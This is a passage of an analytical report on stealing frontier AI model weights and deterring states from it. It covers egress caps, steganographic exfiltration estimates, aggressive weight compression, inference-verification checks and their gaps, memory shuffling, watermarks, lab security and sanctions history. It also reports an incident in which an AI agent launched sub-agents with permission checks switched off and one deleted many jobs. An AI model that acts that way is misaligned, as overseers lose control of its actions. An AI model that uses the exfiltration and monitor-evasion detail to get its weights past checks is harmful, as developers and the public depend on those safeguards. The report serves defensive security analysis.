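Together these controls should reduce the seller's profit. If accounts lasted half a day, a seller who guarantees a month of access for $6 would need 60 of them and could pay no more than 10 cents for each without losing money. Economists have apparently not measured how these controls affect LLMjacking, as they did with LoJack and immobilisers for car theft, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and on how the market works.

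### Policy, state demand and prices

Prices explain much of the behaviour of smugglers and resellers, but those prices depend a good deal on government policy. In summer 2025, demand on China's black market eased after Nvidia announced that Washington would soon license sales of the H20, a less powerful chip. In 2026, a Chinese customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved helped push up prices, so both governments contributed to the shortage.

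The US rule of November 2026 on remote computing power had opposite effects on rents in the United States and China. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of Nvidia B300 chips then came up for sale. According to Freedom Bunker, B300 rents in the United States fell by about 7 per cent from October to late November, while one reseller in China saw rents rise by nearly 10 per cent after mid-November. The period is short and the Chinese figure comes from one reseller, but a worldwide shortage would have raised rents in both countries.

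If the United States lifted its export controls, the Chinese price should fall towards the American one, and thieves would lose much of their reason to send servers abroad. But that might not justify lifting the controls if the government wants to slow Chinese AI development. Economists can estimate how much the controls add to the reward for theft, but the government would still have to judge whether keeping the chips out of China is worth it.

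Prices explain even less when the thief wants the compute for its own use. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says that criminals and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. In one case the intruders were a Chinese cyber-espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. Saving money may have been part of the motive, but a hijacked server also hides who is using it, and no AI company can block a model that the intruders installed themselves. Cheaper rented compute might therefore not stop such a group from stealing. Its victims have a better chance of stopping it if they watch for unexplained work on their own machines.

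## Can weights in daily use be kept from a state?

To steal a developer's weights, a state has to get a very large file out of a guarded building or network. The file's size is the developer's main advantage, while the state's is that a model with customers sends out data all day, so a thief can hide the transfer in that traffic.

The copies that serve the public can be among the most dangerous to lose. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's report on its own risks, the company's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited users can access. The two models differ in their filters, so anyone who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

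### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data may leave, which makes larger files harder to steal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with proposing in 2024 that AI servers be held to the lowest cap their customers can tolerate. Greenblatt also suggested compressing a model's answers before they leave. If compression shrank them to a fifth of their size, the developer could cut the cap to a fifth as well.

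Anthropic has used egress limits since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents these safeguards as protection against both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The company called its first egress limits preliminary and expected to tighten them. Egress limits were still among the ten protections for weights that it listed in August 2026, but the size of the caps isn't public, so outsiders can't work out how long they would delay a thief.

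For a popular service, a cap on total traffic is not enough. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, which they treat as roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its weights fill a 3.6-terabyte file. If 100 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out 3 terabytes of text daily, which is close to the size of that file.

The developer therefore also has to keep the thief's share of the traffic small. It can inspect everything that leaves and block whatever doesn't look like an answer to a customer. A thief who controls the server then has to open customer accounts and hide pieces of the file in the answers sent to them, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief can run at most 200,000 accounts without arousing suspicion, and that at most a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. Under those assumptions,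 the thief can extract 600 megabytes a day, a five-thousandth of the total.

They also assume that the thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights, which is reasonable if the thief is a state. RAND estimated that the most capable state attackers would have a more than 80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, compared with less than 20 per cent for an amateur.

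### How long the theft would take

The number of days the thief needs, *T*, is

T = size of the compressed file ÷ hidden data sent out per day

If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief on any given day, and detection ends the theft, then

chance of success = (1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, a theft that takes 200 days succeeds 13 per cent of the time. If the thief can compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, the theft takes 12.5 days and succeeds 88 per cent of the time. Raising the daily chance of detection to 10 per cent cuts the success rate to 27 per cent. The developer would need a daily chance of about 15 per cent to return the success rate to 13 per cent, so detection must improve roughly in proportion to the thief's compression.

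A service that sends more than text is much easier to steal from. The times below follow from the estimates of Brown and colleagues, who consider compression to as little as one thirty-second of the original size:

| What each user receives in a day | Hidden data per day | Time for the full file | Time for a file 1/32 the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 gigabytes | 16 years | 6 months |
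| The same and one image | 31 gigabytes | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same and half an hour of speech | 607 gigabytes | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same and half an hour of video | 23 terabytes | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

With an assumed 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, the thief in the first row has a 0.2 per cent chance of stealing the full file and an 83 per cent chance of stealing the compressed one. The thieves in the last two rows almost always succeed, whether or not the file is compressed.

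A developer can avoid much of this by producing images, speech and video on separate machines and letting only text pass from the language model to them. The first row then applies to a thief on the language model's server. This separation is harder if a single model produces the text, images and speech.

The weakest number in the calculation is *p*, which nobody has publicly measured at a frontier laboratory. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1 per cent because they assumed a careful thief would adjust to keep the risk low. Their model makes theft look easier than it is, because it ignores that moving more data makes a thief easier to notice and that somebody might notice the computing power used to compress the weights on the hacked servers.

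The model also covers only one attempt. A state with a 13 per cent chance each time would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the developer learned nothing from the failures.

### How far a model can shrink

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, typically to a half or a quarter of the original size. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can go further, accepting a copy that works badly at first and retraining it after the theft for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

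Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original answered 56.5 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25 per cent. After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and some retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent. A model with random starting weights, given the same retraining, scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

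They describe this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The gain is also smaller if the developer's copy is already compressed. Reducing weights from 4 bits each to 1.15 makes them about 3.5 times smaller.

The results for a larger model were worse. Qwen2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on the same test at about 1.5 bits, and still lost five points at 3 bits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers retrained the larger model on 50 million tokens (words or fragments of words) and the smaller one on a billion, and a state would have no reason to retrain a model so little. Still, the best evidence for compression with little loss comes from a model several hundred times smaller than a frontier one.

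For large models, Brown and colleagues rely on extrapolation. In general, the bigger the model, the closer its compressed numbers stayed to the originals. Those of Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, stayed so close that the researchers think a 160-fold reduction may be possible. If so, a model with a trillion parameters would fit into 12.5 gigabytes, and the thief in the text-only example would need three weeks to steal it. But the researchers didn't have the resources to test whether the compressed Llama could still answer questions, and small errors in the numbers might add up to a much worse model.

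A developer can't do much to stop a thief from compressing its weights. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to be harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger. They also examined a proposal by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to keep changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces copied at different times won't fit together. A thief could easily undo this for one layer (one of a model's many stages of calculation). Recovering a whole model appeared to be much harder, so the method may still delay the theft.

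### Checking the model's answers

If a thief can hide data only in the model's answers, the developer can check whether the model would have given those answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). One of them works at Anthropic.

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then draws one at random. The randomness comes from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, question and seed should get the same answer. A second computer can repeat the calculation and compare the results, which will expose a thief who has changed some of the words to carry data.

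In practice, two uncompromised computers sometimes produce different tokens, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways and a tiny difference can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an uncompromised computer was to produce each token, given normal rounding errors, and flag the improbable ones. The thief can still hide data in the choice between nearly tied tokens, but there aren't many near-ties.

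The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it left a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to use, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. They estimate that copying a one-terabyte model would take a thief more than 200 days instead of about a day.

Compression would undo much of that gain. If the thief could shrink the file sixteenfold, the theft would take 12.5 days instead of 200, so output checking has to work together with detection and a low cap. The combination looks much better for a text-only service. In the example with 100 million users, a thief who could hide data in 10 per cent of each answer needed about six months to steal the most compressed file. If checking cut that share to 0.5 per cent, the same theft would take about ten years.

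Checking answers seems affordable. A computer that checks a finished answer can process all its tokens at once, whereas the original machine had to produce them one after another. Rinberg and colleagues say that this is usually three to ten times as fast, so checking every answer might take between a tenth and a third of the computing power needed to write them. That would still be a large expense for a company that spends billions on serving its customers. Checking a random sample would cost less and would probably catch a thief who changes many answers, though one who changes only a few would go undetected for longer.

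False alarms could be more of a problem. Rinberg and colleagues give a rate below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. In a million checks, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A security team could carefully investigate only the smaller number. Some alarms would at least be useful, since the method also catches software bugs.

The protection depends on several conditions:

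- The checking computer must be separate from the servers it checks. A thief who controls both can approve their own answers.
- The thief must not be able to choose the seed, or they could try one after another until the model produced a message they wanted.
- The model itself must not give away its weights. The check confirms that an answer came from the right model, and an answer that the model gives on its own initiative passes.
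- Nothing may leave by another route. A thief who finds an unmonitored connection doesn't need to hide anything in the answers.

It is also unclear how well the method works for frontier models, which run across many more chips than the models tested. More chips could produce more of the harmless disagreements that a thief can exploit.

Anthropic has begun trying to protect weights that are in daily use. In an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026, it announced a prototype that runs on the systems serving its customers and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also attaches digital signatures to all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, to detect any changes on the way. The signatures have already exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't said how much hidden data a thief could still get past the prototype.

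### Reading weights from a chip's memory

The weights sit in the memory of the AI chips while the model is running, so a spy inside a data centre may not need to get them through the model's answers. Many developers rent those chips from cloud companies, whose staff and other customers may be able to reach the same equipment.

Confidential computing is the usual way to protect weights in use, but it has gaps. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that it restricts who may read the chip's memory but does not encrypt its contents. Most AI services run without it because every machine involved has to support it and it slows answers by 10 to 20 per cent. In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the confidential computing built into widely used processors.

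CloakLM makes weights copied from memory harder to use. AI software normally stores weights in large, orderly blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM scatters the blocks and shuffles their order, and only the program that runs the model has access to the arrangement. It also limits the spare capacity on the connection between the chip and the rest of the server, which a spy could use to copy the memory. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Llama and Qwen models ran almost as fast with CloakLM as without it.

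CloakLM's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It is most useful against another customer in a shared data centre or someone who taps a cable. It doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the server's operating system, because that attacker can read the map of where the weights are. A state that obtains a shuffled copy can also spend years reassembling it, though by then the model may no longer be worth the effort.

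### Identifying a stolen copy

A watermark can help a developer find out where its weights were stolen from. Brown and colleagues took a tenth of a second to hide a 128-bit message in the weights of a small model, which is enough to record when and where the developer made that copy. If the copy in each data centre carries a different message and a stolen one turns up, the developer can tell which site to investigate.

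The message survived retraining on 1.2 million tokens. Less than 3 per cent of its bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code restored all of them. But Brown and colleagues marked only one layer and didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. Their own method for shrinking a stolen model would be a harder test, since it throws away small differences between the weights and then retrains the model on up to a billion tokens.

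The developer also has to get hold of the stolen weights to read this kind of mark. That was easy when somebody posted Mistral's "miqu" model on a public website. If an intelligence service keeps the model to itself, the developer will probably never see the file. A company that sells access to a stolen model shows customers only the model's answers, so a court might have to order the company to hand over the weights.

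A watermark does more to discourage insiders who might publish a file, because their copy might be traced back to them. It costs so little that a developer has little reason not to use one, but it is no substitute for stopping the theft.

### Ways around these defences

A state that finds one route slow will look for a faster one. Egress limits and output checking apply to a hacker who sends data over the network, and Brown and colleagues exclude from their analysis anyone who can carry the weights out on a USB drive. If a state can recruit an engineer with access to the file, it doesn't need to spend six months sending hidden messages.

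Research machines are harder to monitor than servers that only answer customers' questions. Those servers behave in much the same way every day, so unusual activity stands out, but researchers move large files between machines, run new code and save many versions of a model.

An incident at Anthropic shows that a company can miss what happens on its sensitive machines. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wasn't logging one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A spy who copied a file would not have left such an obvious trace. Anthropic has since added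 controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

Intruders can also get in through suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in 2026 to get a key to several Anthropic models. They could use Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. They got no weights, and Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. A more careful intruder might go unnoticed for longer than two weeks.

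A spy inside a data centre can defeat several of these measures at once by connecting equipment to a server or removing a disk. Anthropic added physical security to its list of goals only in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own data centres, and it aims to achieve most of the goals by July 2027. By October 2026 it had built a trial version of an isolated research environment, mainly to find out how much the isolation would slow people down, but had not added matching physical protection.

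Anthropic has also become less doubtful about isolated networks. In May 2026 it was sceptical that they would be feasible within one or two years. In October it said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It didn't say which models, or whether any of them would serve the public.

### Where the laboratories stand

The most specific public claim about current security is still the Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. That rating came from unnamed sources, but Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

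Neither company claimed it could stop a capable state. According to Protothema, OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment. It also objected that RAND had no access to its systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating.

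Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that it couldn't stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers. This is better evidence, because a company has little to gain by exaggerating its weaknesses. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the report, Anthropic designed its protections to guard against criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It believes no other frontier developer can stop the stronger attackers either, though it presumably knows much less about its rivals' security than about its own.

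Besides egress limits, the ten protections in the report include two-person approval for access to weights, a block on programs that aren't on an approved list, physical security keys for logging in, and a new login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. These measures are sensible, and several correspond to RAND's third level. But Anthropic blacked out its reservations about six of the ten without saying which, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the egress limits cover every machine that holds weights.

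Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it is adding computing power from several providers, whose security varies, and because its attackers are improving faster than its defences. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive compared with the alternatives as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder. Economists found the same kind of displacement when immobilisers made new cars harder to steal.

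Other developers disclose less. In frameworks published in 2025, xAI said its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing, and Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta wide discretion. Google DeepMind recommended RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, including SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Outsiders can't tell from these targets which level Google has reached.

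### Who can be kept out

A well-run developer can probably keep its weights from most criminals and rival companies today. It can also make remote theft slow for an ordinary state operation, at least if the service produces only text, has a low cap on outgoing data, and has its traffic and outputs checked. The published evidence for this comes from calculations and small models, so the margin of safety is uncertain. There is no good evidence that any developer could stop a state that made the theft a top priority. Such a state can combine hacking with recruited staff, compromised suppliers and physical access.

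A better test would give hired attackers many accounts and control of a server that answers customers, and measure how much of a model they could get out before somebody noticed. The model should be a real one whose loss the developer could accept. A file of random numbers would be easier to guard, because the attackers couldn't compress it. Other teams should start with an employee's login, a supplier's access or a pass to the data centre. An independent evaluator could publish the results without revealing how each attempt worked.

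Such a test would replace the guess about *p* with a measurement. If the developer caught the attackers after 20 days on average, its daily chance of catching them would be about 5 per cent. A thief who needed 200 days would almost certainly fail, while one who needed 12.5 days would succeed about half the time. The evaluators would therefore also have to find out how much a current frontier model can be compressed and still be worth stealing.

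Even if 30 attempts to steal the weights all failed, the true chance of success could still be almost 10 per cent. It would take about 300 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1 per cent. A successful theft would be easier to interpret, because if a team of ten could get the weights out in a month, a state could too.

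## Do penalties and threats change what states do?

Since developers probably can't keep out a state that makes theft a priority, it matters whether threats can deter such a state from trying. The best evidence comes from 2014 and 2015, when the United States pressed China to stop hacking American companies for commercial gain. Chinese hackers broke into fewer networks afterwards, but the decline began before the agreement often credited with it.

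### The indictment and the agreement

On 19 May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including US Steel and Westinghouse, to help Chinese competitors. These were the first US charges against government employees for commercial hacking. China protested and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues.

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and on companies that knowingly used what they stole. By late August, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, newspapers were reporting that Obama's officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage.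 The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, and Obama never imposed the sanctions.

### FireEye's count

The most detailed public figures are in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American network-security company, followed 72 groups that it believed to be based in China or working in China's interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 intrusions by these groups into victims' networks, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the monthly count, which fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

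The decline began in mid-2014, so the agreement of September 2015 can't have started it. The indictment fits the timing much better. But since 2012 Xi had been cracking down on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends, which would have threatened any army hacker who stole for companies on the side. In February 2014 he took charge of a new body for internet security. FireEye attributes the decline to these reforms, to the public exposure of Chinese hacking and to American pressure, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, also mentioned the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV.

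Better concealment probably explains some of the decline in detected intrusions, but hardly all of it. If the true number of intrusions had stayed the same, a drop from 70 to five would mean the hackers had become 14 times harder to detect in two years. One group did replace its tools after a public report exposed them, but another changed nothing between mid-2014 and June 2016.

The work may have moved elsewhere, which is harder to rule out. A new unit with unfamiliar tools might not have shown up in FireEye's figures. Later US charges often concerned hackers for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, rather than the army. Some hackers also changed targets. One group apparently stopped attacking American organisations but went on to break into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

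The blog emptywheel objected that FireEye hadn't shown where the decline took place, and that recent figures might rise as companies discovered old break-ins. In the cases FireEye investigated in 2015, intruders had typically been inside for about five months before anyone noticed. The figures for early 2016 were therefore provisional, but late discovery doesn't explain a decline that had begun two years earlier.

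FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reported that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its investigations had become smaller.

### The American findings of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, concluded that China was still breaking into American companies' networks. In a November update, the office said the attacks seemed to have become more frequent and sophisticated. It was arguing for tariffs, so it had a reason to stress the violations.

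Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, gave a more balanced account that November, saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed but that the number of attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015. In December prosecutors charged two men with hacking for the Ministry of State Security in a campaign that allegedly ran from 2006 to 2018, which would mean that some of the theft continued throughout.

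American pressure may therefore have reduced commercial hacking for two or three years. A reduction that long would be useful for AI, because a frontier model can lose most of its lead in that time. It is unclear why China's restraint weakened. The United States imposed tariffs on China from mid-2018, which left Beijing with less to lose, but the US Trade Representative had reported continued hacking before the first tariffs took effect. Another possible reason is that China had finished reorganising its hackers.

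An agreement like the 2015 one would be hard to apply to model weights. FireEye already had trouble classifying thefts of navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, and AI models have an even wider range of uses. A government could copy a model for its codebreakers, call that ordinary spying, and later pass it to a favoured company.

### Linwei Ding

Prosecutors can also charge the people who carry out a theft. The most detailed court record of a theft of AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who set up a company in China while still employed by Google.

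Ding took documents about Google's computing systems, not model weights. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists designs for Google's own AI chips, details of a specialised networking component, and information about the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He uploaded the documents to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files in their 2025 indictment and presented more than 2,000 pages at the trial.

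Google didn't notice Ding's uploads while they were happening. According to the indictment, it first questioned him in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files from China, and he assured an investigator that he had deleted them. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of his own company, Zhisuan. It found the earlier uploads only when it searched its records, about 19 months after they began. Ding was discovered partly because he needed investors, whereas an intelligence service would have had no reason to have him appear in public.

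In January 2026 a jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. It took three hours to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, which require that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

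The judge's decision depended on when Ding formed his plans. Soon after Ding began copying files, a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that later that year he applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government. But the judge found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the government when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no sign at the trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

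Ding's motives seem to have been mainly commercial at first, and he seems to have seen state support as an opportunity later. This makes things difficult for prosecutors, because a thief may not have had the government in mind when copying the files.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The judge called the theft brazen and exceeded the recommended range of zero to six months. American sentencing guidelines depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, so such a low range suggests the court did not attribute a large loss to the copying. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

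An engineer who expects millions from a new company might accept the risk of a year in prison, although Ding also lost his American career. The deterrent could grow if the Justice Department wins its appeal against the dismissal of the espionage charges, which carry up to 15 years each. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

In October the State Department turned to sanctions, penalising Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" but didn't specify them.

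These sanctions may deter investors more than thieves. An investor who wants to do business in the United States now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. But the penalty came almost three years after Ding left Google and fell on private firms, so it probably did very little harm to the Chinese government.

### Defendants out of reach and the China Initiative

Ding lived in California, where the police could arrest him. None of the five officers charged in 2014 has ever stood trial. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped hackers steal plans for American military aircraft, did go to prison, but only because he was in Canada when the United States asked for his arrest.

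An indictment still has some effect on a hacker who stays at home, because it exposes their methods and makes foreign travel dangerous, possibly for life. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei when he landed in Milan. US prosecutors accuse him of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security. These effects fall mainly on individuals, though, and an intelligence service can replace an officer who can no longer travel.

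Domestic prosecutions can also do harm. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight the theft of trade secrets for China. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Many cases were against academics accused of hiding links with China on official forms. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted at the time of the analysis, partly because many of the others were abroad.

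Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative in February 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

By then many innocent scientists were afraid. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023, roughly 60 per cent had felt pressure to leave the country. Researchers at Stanford estimated that departures of Chinese-born scientists had risen by 75 per cent since the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and generous Chinese funding probably explain part of the increase. Still, scientists who emigrate legally take years of know-how with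 them, so a badly aimed campaign against theft can give a rival the expertise it was meant to protect.

### After the naming of six companies

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, but they don't claim that it gave any orders.

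The advisory is unusually specific about which company used which model, but not always reliable. It says DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two models on that list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, weren't released until August and September 2025. The error doesn't disprove the accusation, but it makes it easier for DeepSeek to dispute. Many such errors would make it harder for accusers to justify sanctions to other governments.

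China rejected American claims of this kind and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The United States has apparently not sanctioned the six companies for distillation so far. The October sanctions concerned Ding's documents, a separate case.

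The US government had already been reluctant to act. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported that in 2025 a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which bars companies from buying American goods without a licence. The government then held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still called for such listings and for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

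A listing might not have changed much anyway. The United States put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the three agencies say it had copied billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. Companies can also get round a listing. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that after the United States restricted the server maker Sugon in 2019, its leaders carried on through a new company, Nettrix. The United States did not list Nettrix until 2025.

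Members of Congress have also concentrated on defence. A bill introduced on 22 October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. If the bill doesn't pass by early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

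The Chinese companies' conduct has changed somewhat, but apparently because distillation became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, says that better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, and that Moonshot responded by copying from Google's and Meta's models instead. Switching to other targets doesn't suggest fear of punishment. These claims come from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has denied that its latest model owes its performance to distillation.

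The US rule of November 2026 on remote computing power could hurt the companies more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. But the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil, so it gives them no reason to stop.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the restrictions to widen the American lead at first but to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers over time, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If he is right, the United States will have less to threaten China with in future.

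### When a threat raises the cost

In the formula for a state that faces punishment, the expected penalty is *rS*, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its cost to the state. The American measures differed a great deal on both:

| Measure | Chance that the state pays (*r*) | Cost to the state (*S*) | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges against five officers, 2014 | High, since the charges were public | Low: embarrassment and five officers who can't travel | Intrusions began to fall soon afterwards, but other causes are possible |
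| Threat of sanctions, 2015 | High, with a state visit weeks away | High: lost business and a spoiled summit | A pledge within weeks, and fewer intrusions for perhaps two or three years |
| Sanctions over Ding's documents, 2026 | Already imposed | Low: five private firms | None reported |
| Naming of six companies, 2026 | Low, since Washington had avoided listings | Potentially high for companies that trade abroad | Denials, and no reported retreat |

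The 2015 threat had several advantages that Washington could try to reproduce. It had a deadline, and China could avoid the penalty by making a promise, without confessing to anything. China also had to give up only commercial theft, which mattered less to its security than the spying it could continue. There is no comparable public case in which threats made a major power give up theft it considered vital.

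That is a serious limitation for model weights, because if a government believes a model would give it a military advantage, the penalty has to outweigh that advantage. The United States has continued to suffer ordinary military and political intrusions. In January 2025 it sanctioned a Shanghai hacker over a break-in at its Treasury, and a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon, a large espionage campaign against telephone networks, according to Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*.

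Threats seem more likely to work against companies that steal or distil models for profit. Alibaba sells abroad and needs foreign chips, so it has a lot to lose.

### The missing evidence

Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many thefts went undiscovered, so the decline after 2014 may look larger than it was. But a theft that officials considered and rejected leaves no public trace. Threats may therefore work more often than the record shows.

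Better data on past hacking could help separate the effect of China's promises from that of its military reform. Researchers would need a fixed group of companies, all searched in the same way, with intrusions dated by when they began. They could then compare countries, because China made similar promises to Britain in October 2015, Australia in April 2017 and Canada in June 2017. Hacking should have fallen at different times in each country if the promises mattered, but at about the same time everywhere if military reform was the cause. FireEye found only 80 intrusions outside the United States, spread over 25 countries, which is too few for this test.

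Only internal Chinese records, like the Soviet ones Vetrov photographed in Moscow, could show what officials weighed up before they decided. AI laboratories could start by reporting attempted thefts, and the likely country of origin, to a confidential register. Analysts could then check whether attempts from one country fell after it was threatened while those from other countries did not. Attempts are more useful for this than successes, because no one has confirmed a theft of frontier weights. If the laboratories recorded an average of 20 independent attempts a month, a month with ten or fewer would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time.

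## What is a stolen model worth to the thief?

A threat deters a theft only if the penalty outweighs the gain, and the gain from a stolen model is hard to estimate. It depends on how many chips the thief has, how soon a free model becomes as good, and whether the thief could get much of the same ability another way. In the espionage view's formula, *V* is the difference between what the thief can do with the stolen model and what they could do with the best alternative.

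### What the weights contain

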